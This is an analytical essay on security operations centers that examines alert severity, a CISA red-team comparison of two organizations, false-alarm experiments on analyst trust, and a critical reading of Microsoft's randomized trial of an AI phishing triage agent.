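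### Severity labels as advice about where to look

An alert's severity label usually reflects both how harmful the activity would be and how sure the tool is, though vendors weigh the two differently. It does not establish whether the alert is true. In a busy SOC, the label works as a recommendation about which alerts to look at first. Analysts who start at the top of the queue are following it, even if they believe most of the alerts are worthless.

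Suppose three analysts each get through 20 alerts an hour, or 480 between them in an eight-hour day. If 500 high-severity alerts arrive each day, nearly all of them false, the analysts never reach a medium-severity one, however good they are at judging those. Now suppose one badly written rule produces 300 of the 500, and somebody fixes it. The analysts can finish the remaining 200 and have time for 280 others, without having to trust the tool any more than before.

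Something like this may have happened at A. If so, the staff trusted the tool's ranking too much and responded too little to its alerts. CISA's remark about more severe false positives suggests that they worked strictly in order of severity, but they may instead have stopped paying attention to the whole queue.

Following the severity labels is usually sensible. In an analysis of 25 million alerts published by The Hacker News (2026) in May 2026, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts. On laptops, servers and other endpoints, the share was nearly 2%. A team that ignored those two categories would therefore still see an alert for about 99% of the incidents. The article also reports that the average organization misses about 54 real threats a year this way, which it presents as 1% of 450,000 annual alerts. That yearly figure is unreliable, because 1% of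 450,000 is 4,500. The incident figure also leaves out incidents that began with medium alerts, so it doesn't support ignoring those, and B's staff contained the first break-in by acting on them.

Averages like these are also less reassuring against a skilled intruder. At A, the testers used BloodHound, a free tool for mapping a network's accounts and permissions, and IntelFusions reports that they had modified it to avoid matching the EDR software's signatures. An intruder who avoids known patterns will tend to set off only alerts about slightly unusual behavior, which tools often rate as less severe, so the severity labels may be least reliable for the most capable attackers. An analyst with good specificity, in Lee and See's sense, would trust a "low" label on a common virus more than a "low" label on strange behavior by an administrator's account.

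### Noise, separate teams and the authority to act

CISA gave several reasons for A's failure, and more trust in the alerts would have fixed only some of them.

One problem was that A had not tuned its alerts. CISA advises organizations to establish what normal activity looks like and filter it out so that unusual events stand out. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a note from the water sector's security body, B succeeded because its defenders had this kind of knowledge and were free to act fast, "not because of a bigger budget". The note gives no budget figures for either organization, so the claim about budget is hard to assess.

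Tuning is also risky, because analysts never see the alerts that a filter removes. Intruders who take over an administrator's tools can look much like an administrator. If A had filtered out routine SCCM activity, it might also have filtered out the one real alert that its staff discussed.

A also ran several SOCs with different EDR products, and the staff of one could not see another's alerts. SOC staff and system owners did not talk to each other either. This separation probably explains the SCCM decision better than distrust does. The defenders took the alert seriously enough to discuss it, but nobody in the conversation could say what the server did. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, lists such silos among the main lessons of the test, along with technology sprawl and cloud blind spots.

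A's analysts also had what CISA called "limited personnel authority" and no written procedures for escalating an alert. The more expensive the next step, the surer an analyst needs to be that the alert is real. As with Target's alerts, a step is worth taking if the chance that the alert is real exceeds the step's cost divided by the loss it would prevent, assumed here to be $1 million.

| Step | Assumed cost | Worth taking if the chance is above |
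|---|---|---|
| Isolate one employee's workstation | $200 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Escalate and find out what a server does | $500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Take an important server offline | $50,000 | 1 in 20 |

The costs are invented, but their order is realistic. If the SCCM alert had a one-in-500 chance of being real, A's defenders would have been right not to take the server offline but wrong to close the alert. The middle option was the sensible one, but it was the hardest for them to take because they had no escalation procedure. Analysts who can only close an alert or take drastic action will close most alerts.

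ComplianceHub attributes B's two-minute isolation to delegation rather than tools. This is the site's own interpretation, but it is plausible, since two minutes leaves little time to ask a manager for permission. Isolating a workstation is also easy to undo. A manager who lets analysts do it on their own judgment accepts that some employees will be interrupted in exchange for a faster response, and the analysts can then act on an alert they are unsure about.

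### What two organizations can show

Conditions at the two SOCs were less similar than IntelFusions suggests when it describes them as "under identical pressure". The emails at A came from a trusted internal address, while those at B came from outside. The organizations also differed in sector, noise, team structure and authority. Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so the test cannot show which mattered most, or whether B would have done as well with A's queue.

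The best-documented decisions at the two organizations also differed in difficulty. B's staff isolated three ordinary workstations, while A's staff had to judge an alert about a server whose purpose they didn't know. It would be fairer to compare B's response with how A's analysts handled alerts on the four workstations the testers reached first, but much less is public about that. B's staff may also have been unusually watchful later in the test because they had just caught three infections.

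Organization A had detection software and received real alerts, so a lack of tools cannot fully explain why it failed to respond. B's staff acted quickly on alerts labeled only medium, so a team can contain an intrusion without a top-severity warning. Their speed did not protect B's cloud, though. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that neither organization restricted how applications, as opposed to people, could sign in to its cloud services. CISA's testers have never seen an organization impose that restriction.

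Earlier tests suggest that A was not unusual. CISA (2023) reported on an organization with a "mature cyber posture" that failed to detect the testers even when they tried to provoke a response. CISA (2024) described a test at a federal agency in which the testers posed as a foreign government's hackers and began without warning the defenders. Nobody at the agency noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, and one weakness was a failure to analyze EDR alerts properly each day. B's quick response is perhaps the more surprising result. But organizations volunteer for these tests and CISA publishes few of them, so we cannot infer from them how common either outcome is.

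A repeat test at A could give some evidence about which remedy works. A has several SOCs, so it could assign them at random to have their alerts tuned, to have their analysts authorized to isolate workstations, or to stay unchanged. CISA could then attack the parts of the network that each SOC watches and compare the responses, though with so few teams the result would still be rough.

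## How a tool's past errors change analysts' trust: two experiments

Organization A's analysts faced thousands of false positives. The cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms teach people to ignore true ones, is a common explanation for what happens in such places. CISA's test could not isolate this effect because Organization A also had separate teams and no escalation procedure. Layman and Roden (2023) set out to isolate it in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* by giving two groups the same task and changing only the share of false alarms. A second experiment, with an AI triage tool, suggests that a single early mistake can also affect trust for a long time.

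### Fifty alarms about impossible travel

The participants were 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in autumn 2019, most of them students. Each played a junior analyst reviewing "impossible travel" alarms, which a detection system raises when one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. A thief may have the password, but the cause can also be innocent, such as a VPN, which routes a person's traffic through another location. Participants had details of the logins and a playbook with typical travel times and advice, and they decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst.

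One group received 25 true alarms and 25 false ones. The other received 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, a false alarm rate of 86%. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the system was and gave no feedback during the main task. They dropped one participant who failed an attention check.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 25 | 26 |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
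| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| All decisions that were right (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The second group's median precision was 47 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 59%. The paper's summary gives the drop as 47%. The second group also took 40% longer. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of true alarms escalated was not.

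The drop in precision comes almost entirely from the mix of alarms, not from worse judgment. The averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%. If the first group had received the second group's alarms and escalated at the same rates as before, it would have escalated about 5.5 of the seven true alarms and 12 of the 43 false ones, for a precision of 31%. Layman and Roden conclude that a 50% false alarm rate would make analysts considerably more accurate, but both groups were right about three-quarters of the time. A lower false alarm rate would be very valuable because it would save senior analysts from wasted escalations, but there is little sign here that it would make junior analysts better at telling true alarms from false ones.

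The detection result is weak evidence, consistent with false alarms having either no effect or a fairly serious one. There were only seven true alarms, so missing one lowered a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points. The second group's median was slightly higher than the first group's, but its mean was nine points lower. Even if false alarms had no effect, a difference like the one observed would arise by chance about one time in ten.

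*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), a master's thesis, appears to describe the same sessions, since the two groups' average times match to the hundredth of a minute. The thesis counts only two true alarms in the second group, a false alarm rate of 96%. On that count, the second group caught 98% of the true alarms and the first group 84%. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), a paper on the collection of 73 alarms used in the experiment, gives a total of 30 true alarms, although the scenarios it describes add up to 25. The researchers seem to have reclassified about five alarms between the thesis and the later work. Whether the group with more false alarms caught more attacks or fewer depends on how those alarms are classified.

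Details in the thesis also weaken the result on time. Roden had planned three groups but accidentally gave a whole class of 20 students the login codes for the 50% group, then used the remaining participants to even out the numbers. People who volunteered individually averaged 23.6 minutes, compared with 16.7 for all participants, and most of these volunteers ended up in the group with more false alarms. If all 11 had been in that group, its other 15 members would have averaged about 16 minutes, only two more than the 50% group. The additional false alarms probably still slowed participants somewhat, but the 40% estimate may be too high.

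### Does crying wolf teach people to ignore alarms?

The experiment provides little support for the cry-wolf account. The group with more false alarms spent longer on each one, an average of 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6, and did not clearly miss more attacks. One participant in that group reported escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

The participants also never learned when an alarm had been false, and they faced no penalty for escalating one. They had no time limit, and most finished in under 20 minutes. Working analysts do discover that most alarms lead to nothing, and checking them takes time they could have spent on the rest of the queue. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that working analysts learn to ignore alarms.

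Earlier laboratory studies, which Layman and Roden review, found a larger effect. People who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on roughly that share of its alarms. This is a poor strategy if they cannot tell real alarms from false ones, because someone who acts on a random quarter of the alarms will miss three quarters of the real dangers. People who had too little information to check an alarm tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them. The Wilmington participants could check each alarm against the playbook in about 20 seconds, which may be why they did neither.

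Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid and nurses responded more slowly to real emergencies. But Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts about aircraft on converging paths, 47% of which were false. They found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true ones no less often and no more slowly. The controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

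A controller watching the radar has a second source of information, so may need the alarm only as a backup. Most SOC analysts learn of an attack from the alert, so they are probably more like the nurses, and their false alarm rates are also closer to the hospitals'. Layman and Roden report that in an earlier experiment, people got worse at detecting malicious emails only when 99% of the messages were harmless. If the effect appears only at such extreme rates, comparing 50% with 86% would miss it.

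False alarms can also damage trust in only part of what a tool does. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) link false alarms to lower compliance and missed dangers to lower reliance, as Meyer defines those terms. An analyst could therefore stop believing a tool's malicious verdicts but still accept its benign ones.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

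Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The analyst said the team still had to look at them. One survey participant also reported that one in 100 alarms was a real threat, but another reported 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed.

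The interviews suggest that many of these alarms are not errors by the tool. Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from what one of them called "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the organization has a legitimate reason for the activity or has decided to tolerate it. One SOC received large numbers of accurate alerts about outdated Java because its clients ran a lot of it.

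Another client apparently sold drop-leaf tables. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off a database-attack alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off, because the next alert might be a real attack. They presumably learned to ignore it for that client, which is sensible as long as the habit doesn't spread to other clients.

A team that records benign triggers as false positives will underestimate its detector, even though the problem is mostly a lack of information about the business. Organization A may have made this mistake after its server alert. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that vendors and researchers count false alarms and benign triggers separately.

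Analysts also had more confidence in alarms from rules that they had written themselves and that combined several sources of data. One incident responder said the team could not have "really high respect" for a commercial tool that gave no reason for its alarms. This trust is fairly specific in Lee and See's sense, although it depends on whether an alarm can be explained as well as on how often it has been right.

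Some analysts, however, reported alarms even when they doubted them. Some of the SOCs monitored other companies' networks for a fee, and an engineer at one of them said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. They passed on a lot of alarms to be safe, much as some of the Wilmington participants did. Whether frequent false alarms make analysts neglectful or overly cautious seems to depend partly on whom they answer to, and for which mistake.

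Analysts may not be able to say how past alarms have shaped their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but hardly ever gave a correct justification. If much of this skill is a feeling for what is usually harmless, years of false alarms could change it without anyone noticing.

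### An AI that makes a mistake early

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) studied an AI that advised people on every alert, whereas the tools discussed so far raise an alarm or stay silent. Participants worked through a simulated queue of clearly harmless, clearly malicious, borderline and misleading alerts. For each alert, the AI recommended a priority and severity, gave a brief explanation, and indicated its confidence through wording or visual emphasis. Some of its advice was wrong. The researchers logged participants' decisions and response times, occasionally asked them to explain their reasoning, and discussed the session with them afterwards.

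Some participants gradually accepted more of the AI's recommendations, decided faster and checked less, and called their later decisions "obvious". Others received a misleading recommendation early and remained skeptical. They kept verifying the AI's advice and often overrode it, even after it had improved. Some people switched between the two approaches depending on how serious or unclear an alert was. These patterns tended to persist once formed, and a serious failure was more likely to change them than a gradual improvement was.

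Participants also accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and some mentioned the AI's tone as a reason. They moved toward automatic acceptance faster after long runs of high-confidence recommendations. Assertive language could temporarily persuade even skeptics, but people who already resisted the AI took cautious phrasing as confirmation of their doubts.

These findings are plausible, but the evidence behind them is thin. Malamas and Koutras don't report how many people took part, how often the AI was wrong, or any statistical tests, and not all the participants were SOC analysts. Without the AI's error rate, we cannot tell whether the people who accepted nearly everything were over-trusting it or the skeptics were under-trusting it. Faster decisions aren't clear evidence of trust in the AI either, because the Wilmington participants also sped up as they went along,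 and they had no AI recommendations.

A more basic problem with the claim about early errors is that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same AI behavior, so everyone should have met the same early mistakes. The participants who "encountered" an early error were perhaps those who noticed it. People who notice a misleading recommendation may already be more skilled or more suspicious, and such people would check more later regardless of what the AI had done first. Researchers have to vary the order to separate the two explanations.

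In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) varied the order of a simulated AI's correct and incorrect answers, though the task was identifying insects and spiders, not security threats. Participants saw 40 photographs with species labels from the AI. Of these labels, 19 were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology for at least a year.

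Trained participants who saw the errors first reported much lower average trust than those who saw the same errors last. Only eight of the 27 in the errors-first group said their trust had risen as the labels improved, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One had noticed the improvement but found the early misidentifications "too scandalous". Of the 28 trained participants who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell. The untrained participants trusted the system too much in either order, probably because they could not spot its mistakes.

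This experiment supports the idea of a lasting first impression better than the security experiment does, but only for people who can recognize an error. It measured stated trust, which can differ from behavior. An opening run of 21 wrong answers is also far worse than one misleading alert, and it is reasonable to distrust a system that is wrong more than half the time. Still, both trained groups saw the same 40 labels and formed different opinions of them. If the result carries over to SOCs, experienced analysts are more likely to give up on a tool after a bad start, while first-tier interns are more likely to accept its mistakes from the beginning.

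Better evidence on wording also comes from outside security. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of adding hedges to an AI's statements. When researchers who knew which statements were wrong hedged exactly those, people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 hedged statements were correct. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on the wrong statements it hedged and 18 points on correct statements overall, and neither change was statistically significant. Cautious wording helps if it appears on the statements that are wrong. A vendor that makes every verdict sound more modest may move analysts from over-trust toward under-trust without helping them tell good verdicts from bad ones.

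### Introducing a new tool

A steady stream of false alarms and a memorable early failure can both leave an analyst distrusting a tool, but they call for different responses. False alarms keep taking up time even when an analyst's trust is perfectly calibrated, and training on trust would do little about them. A team should therefore reduce their number before expecting analysts to take each alert seriously. It could turn the tool on first for the types of alert where it is most precise, and record benign triggers separately so that someone can add the missing business context.

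An early failure wastes little time, but it can give an analyst a wrong idea of how good the tool is. Whether an analyst sees one is largely a matter of luck. Suppose 20 analysts start using a tool whose verdicts are right 90% of the time, and they can recognize its errors. Each analyst has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of seeing at least one error in the first five verdicts. If the analysts see different alerts, about eight will see an early failure and twelve will not. If the lasting-impression account is right, the team will split into people who check too much and people who check too little.

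A team could reduce the effect of this luck by having everyone start with the same set of past alerts whose outcomes are known. In a set of 50, this tool should make about five mistakes, and the trainer can make sure they include missed attacks as well as false alarms. Nourani and colleagues suggest a similar introduction, which shows right and wrong outputs and explains the system's known weaknesses, though they add that the approach needs further research. It may be worth repeating the exercise after a major update, since skeptical analysts may not notice that the tool has improved.

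That set should include missed attacks because analysts seldom learn of them in daily work, so the early failures they remember will mostly be false alarms. A vendor could avoid false alarms by setting the tool to flag only near-certain attacks during its first weeks. The tool would then miss more attacks, but analysts would see an almost unbroken run of correct malicious verdicts. Malamas and Koutras report that after an early run of correct recommendations, participants often began accepting them almost automatically.

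## When the AI wrongly says an email is safe: the Microsoft trial of 2025

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of how an AI system's wrong verdicts on suspicious emails affect analysts' decisions. The trial involved 167 professional security analysts and included planted errors, comparing analysts who saw the AI's verdicts with analysts who judged the same emails without them. When the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without AI.

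Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the system, and uses this result to argue that analysts should not review the emails the system clears. The numbers support that advice less well than Bono suggests.

### How the trial worked

Many companies ask employees to report emails that look like phishing (messages meant to trick people into giving away a password or opening malware). Microsoft says that in most organizations, more than 90% of these reports are harmless. Its Phishing Triage Agent classifies each reported email and writes a short explanation. It closes the reports it judges harmless and leaves the others for an analyst.

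The trial used 93 emails picked at random from those Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to test the analysts' trust. To produce a wrongly cleared email, the researchers switched a malicious email's verdict to harmless and attached an explanation suited to a harmless message. For example, a malicious email posing as Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. In total, they marked ten malicious emails as harmless and five harmless ones as malicious.

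Each analyst judged 25 emails:

| | AI verdict: malicious | AI verdict: benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 4 | 1 (planted error) |
| Harmless emails | 1 (planted error) | 19 |

The agent's precision and recall were both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. 95% of its benign verdicts were right.

Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the Control group got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the Aware group saw the agent's verdicts and could open its explanations. Their queue put the five emails it had flagged before the twenty it had cleared. The 59 in the Blind group got the same order as the Aware group but did not know an AI had produced it. For each email, everyone could open screenshots, the text, a list of links and cleaned copies of any attachments. They had to call each email malicious or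 non-malicious and could not go back.

The Aware group was also told, accurately, that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. Few working analysts know this much about their tools. If people in this group trusted a benign verdict too much, it was probably not because they overestimated the agent's average accuracy.

Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. A correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email. Bono ranked the analysts on points and on speed and multiplied the two percentiles. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who made an honest effort $35. An analyst who was faster than 90% of the others but outscored only 40% would tie with one who beat 60% on both. All three groups therefore had a reason to hurry, so the trial cannot show how much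 hurrying contributed to their mistakes.

### What the verdicts changed

The table gives the share of analysts who misjudged each kind of email. The Control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how hard each kind of email was to judge without them.

| Email and AI verdict | Wrong, with the verdict | Wrong, without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
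| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so the percentages reflect small numbers of people. About 26 of the 56 Aware analysts missed the wrongly cleared attack, compared with 9 of the 52 in the Control group. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 46. The harm is hard to doubt, but its size is uncertain, and all of these results come from ten emails.

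The verdicts still helped on balance. The percentages imply that the Aware group judged 83% of all the emails in the queue correctly and the Control group 68%. Analysts gained more from the correct verdicts, which were far more common, than they lost from the wrong ones. The agent was right on 23 of the 25 emails (92%), so it would have done better alone than the analysts who could overrule it.

Analysts seem to have kept questioning the AI's benign verdicts. Without AI, the average analyst called 7.5 of the twenty emails the AI had cleared malicious, although only one was. With the verdict on the screen, the average fell to 3.2. The Aware group still rejected 16% of the benign verdicts after being told that about 5% were wrong, so by that measure it trusted them too little. But most of the verdicts it rejected were correct, and it accepted the one wrong verdict almost half the time.

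Signal detection theory offers a way to separate an analyst's ability to tell attacks from harmless emails from a general readiness to call things malicious. The measure of ability is

*d′* = *z*(share of attacks flagged) − *z*(share of harmless emails flagged),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A *d′* of zero means guessing. On the emails that the agent cleared, *d′* comes to about 1.3 without AI (83% and 35%) and 1.2 with it (54% and 14%). These are rough figures, since they pool people of different skill, but they are nearly equal. The benign verdict seems to have left the analysts about as able to tell the emails apart as before, and much less willing to call any of them an attack. That saved them many false alarms and cost them some real attacks.

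The order of the queue may also have contributed. Control analysts saw five malicious emails scattered among the harmless ones, and each was a reminder that attacks were present. Aware analysts saw all the flagged emails first, then the wrongly cleared attack somewhere in a run of nineteen harmless emails. The Blind group saw the same run without verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered, but the paper does not report that rate. For a SOC that sorts its queue by the AI's verdict, 46% is the relevant figure because it includes the effects of both the verdict and the order. But if the order caused most of the extra misses, hiding the verdict would not prevent them.

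### Did the analysts rubber-stamp malicious verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The evidence is that the Aware group called flagged emails malicious about as often as the Control group did, and that it spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

Taken literally, the claim is right. An analyst who rubber-stamped the AI's verdicts would have accepted every wrong malicious verdict, and the Aware group accepted 54% of them. Copying all 25 verdicts would have earned 35 of the 40 possible points in almost no time, while the average analyst scored about 33 with the verdicts and 29 without AI. Most of the Aware group evidently did some checking of their own.

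The Aware analysts accepted 81% of the malicious verdicts, after hearing that about 80% were correct. People in the alarm studies that Layman and Roden reviewed also matched their acceptance rate to the stated accuracy. But the Aware analysts' checking was unreliable. They rejected one in eight of the correct malicious verdicts and accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

The comparison with the Control group is also weak evidence that wrong malicious verdicts had no influence. Without any AI, analysts misjudged these harmless emails 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The emails probably looked suspicious, because the researchers needed a malicious explanation that did not obviously conflict with the content. With about 25 errors in one group and 30 in the other, the result is compatible with anything from a 13-point improvement to a 24-point worsening. A 24-point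 effect would be almost as large as the one Bono found for benign verdicts.

Benign verdicts probably mislead people more than malicious ones do, but the trial does not settle this. Testing it requires comparing the two effects, 29 points and 6 points, rather than their p-values. If we treat the answers as independent, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

Radiologists have shown a different pattern. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with results invented by the researchers. Twelve of the invented results were wrong. When the supposed AI called a cancer case normal, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to between 21% and 33%, depending on how the result was presented. On the healthy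 cases, they too had been close to chance without AI, with a 51% rate of unnecessary follow-up scans. That rate rose to between 80% and 86% when the supposed AI called a healthy case abnormal.

The analysis covered only five radiologists, and an extra scan may feel like a safer choice than flagging an email. Experience could also matter. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* studied nine readers of brain scans. Wrong AI findings cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but did not change that share for very experienced readers. Of Bono's 167 analysts, 44 had less than a year of experience and 58 had more than three, but the paper does not break down responses to planted errors by experience.

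If the asymmetry is real, the scoring does not explain it. Accepting a benign verdict unchecked carried a 5% chance of losing four points, and accepting a malicious verdict carried a 20% chance of losing one point, so the expected loss was 0.2 points either way. A more likely explanation is that these analysts were already suspicious. Without AI, they called more than a third of the harmless emails malicious. Because they already tended to think emails were malicious, a benign verdict had more room to change their answers. A malicious verdict might have the larger effect in a SOC where analysts habitually look for a reason to close an alert, as Kersten and colleagues' interns often did.

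The paper's time figures need correcting. Its table is labeled in seconds per email and gives 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the "full corpus" in the Aware group. Two seconds is too short to read an email, its links and its attachments, and an overall average cannot exceed the averages of both its parts. The figures fit together if read as minutes, with the full-corpus figure as a total. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and twenty harmless ones at 1.8 take 50 minutes. The Control group's figures of 1.9, 2.4 and 56.9 fit the same way.

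On this reading, Aware analysts spent nearly an extra minute on each malicious email. Bono takes the extra time as a sign of diligence, but the order of the emails could also explain it. Most of the Aware group's malicious emails came at the start of the queue, when people are still learning the task and work slowly, while the Control group's were spread throughout. The Blind group's times would also help here, but the paper does not give them by type of email. The extra time did not make analysts any better at spotting a wrong malicious verdict.

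### Should the AI close what it judges harmless?

Microsoft's product already closes emails automatically when the AI judges them benign, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. In the trial, the Aware group had to review every email instead, which allowed Bono to calculate what automatic closure would have done. The argument for automatic closure is that analysts usually agree with a benign verdict even when it is wrong, so their review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

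We can use the trial's percentages to work out whether it adds little. Suppose 500 reported emails arrive, 100 of them malicious, and the agent is as accurate as it was in the trial. It flags 80 of the malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, and clears the other 20 malicious emails and 380 harmless ones.

| | AI closes what it clears | Analysts review all, with verdicts | Analysts review all, without AI |
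|---|---|---|---|
| Emails reviewed | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Missed among the 20 attacks that the AI cleared | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Missed among the 80 attacks that the AI flagged | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Attacks caught, of 100 | 70 | 81 | 82 |
| Harmless emails wrongly flagged, of 400 | 11 | 64 | 143 |
| Analyst time | about 5½ hours | about 17 hours | about 19 hours |

The times are correct only if the paper's table is in minutes. The time for closure also depends on Bono's productivity figures, which imply a little over three minutes per flagged email.

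An analyst misled 46% of the time still catches the other 54%, or 11 of the 20 attacks that closure would miss, which is more than a minimal benefit. Catching them takes about eleven more hours of work and produces 53 more false alarms, or roughly an hour and five false alarms per attack. Assuming an analyst's time costs $100 an hour and a false alarm costs $20 to sort out, each extra attack costs about $200 to catch. If 11.8% of emails were malicious, as in Microsoft's random sample, it would cost about twice as much.

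Many companies would pay that to prevent a password theft. Others might reasonably decline, because someone has already recognized a reported email as suspicious, and the remaining danger lies mostly with colleagues who received a copy and did not report it. The analysts may also have more urgent alerts to review. Each company has to weigh the money against the risk, and knowing that analysts tend to agree with the AI is not enough to settle that decision.

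Bono finds no statistically significant difference in recall between closure and unaided work at 80% agent accuracy. Average recall was 70% with closure and 79% for the Control group. (The percentages by type of email imply 82% for the Control group, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.) Adjusting for experience shrinks the gap from nine points to four (p = 0.497). Bono concludes that the productivity gains come with "no protection costs". But the best estimate is still a loss, and a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss of several points.

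The adjustment is a little puzzling. Analysts with less than a year of experience had recall eight or nine points higher than the others, perhaps because juniors do more of this work. The Aware group had fewer of these analysts (20%, compared with 31% in the Control group), and that difference alone would account for about one point of recall.

Closure looks better as the agent improves. With closure, overall recall is the agent's recall multiplied by 0.88, the share of correct malicious verdicts that analysts accept. It matches the unaided analysts' 82% when the agent's recall is about 93% (0.82 / 0.88). Some newer agents score above that on tests with other kinds of alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports an agent that missed 14 of 475 real incidents, a recall of 97.1%, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports one that missed 7 of 225 attacks, a recall of 96.9%.

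At 97% recall, a team using closure would catch 85 of the 100 attacks in the example. Reviewing the cleared emails as well would raise this to 87, but would take about seven hours per additional attack. Few teams would think that worthwhile, provided the agent performs this well on their own email. Averages may also hide types of incident that the agent handles less well. In *SIR-Bench*, the agent caught 99.3% of the incidents that involved password guessing and 94.0% of those that involved misconfigured systems, so a team could let it close one type of alert and keep reviewing another.

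Another argument for closure does not appear in the paper. The planted errors were attacks that the agent had recognized before its verdict was switched. Unaided analysts caught 83% of them, so they were not especially deceptive. Attacks that an agent truly misses are likely to look more innocent to people too. Analysts would then catch fewer of them, with or without the agent's verdict, so closing them unseen would lose fewer detections than the table suggests.

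Instead of closing all the cleared emails or reviewing all of them, a team could have analysts review a random sample with the agent's verdict hidden. If the analysts performed like the Control group, reviewing 40 of the 400 emails would take a little over an hour and a half, and they would catch one or two of the about two attacks in the sample. This would protect very few people directly, but over several weeks it would give the team its own estimate of how often the agent is wrong. The analysts might do somewhat worse than the Control group, because only one in twenty of these emails is an attack, compared with one in five of the Control group's.

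### What "6.5 times" means

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure applies under automatic closure, when the agent makes no mistakes and 11.8% of emails are malicious. At 80% precision, it falls to 5.0. It falls further, to 3.1, if the share of malicious emails is also raised to 20%, as in the queues the analysts worked through. By comparing the Aware and Blind groups, Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to removing harmless emails from the queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

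When Microsoft made the agent generally available in November 2025, Pinkston (2025) shortened the result to "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*. That figure cannot be right, because the Control group already found about four in five of the malicious emails. Even with a perfect agent, closure raised the number found in a given queue by only 17%.

The announcement also advertises a 77% improvement in accuracy, meaning the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, again with an agent that made no errors. Under closure, analysts can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, so precision is perfect if the agent raises none. With an agent that was 80% accurate, the F1 score rose to 0.77. That is still a large improvement, and it comes from fewer false alarms, since recall did not rise.

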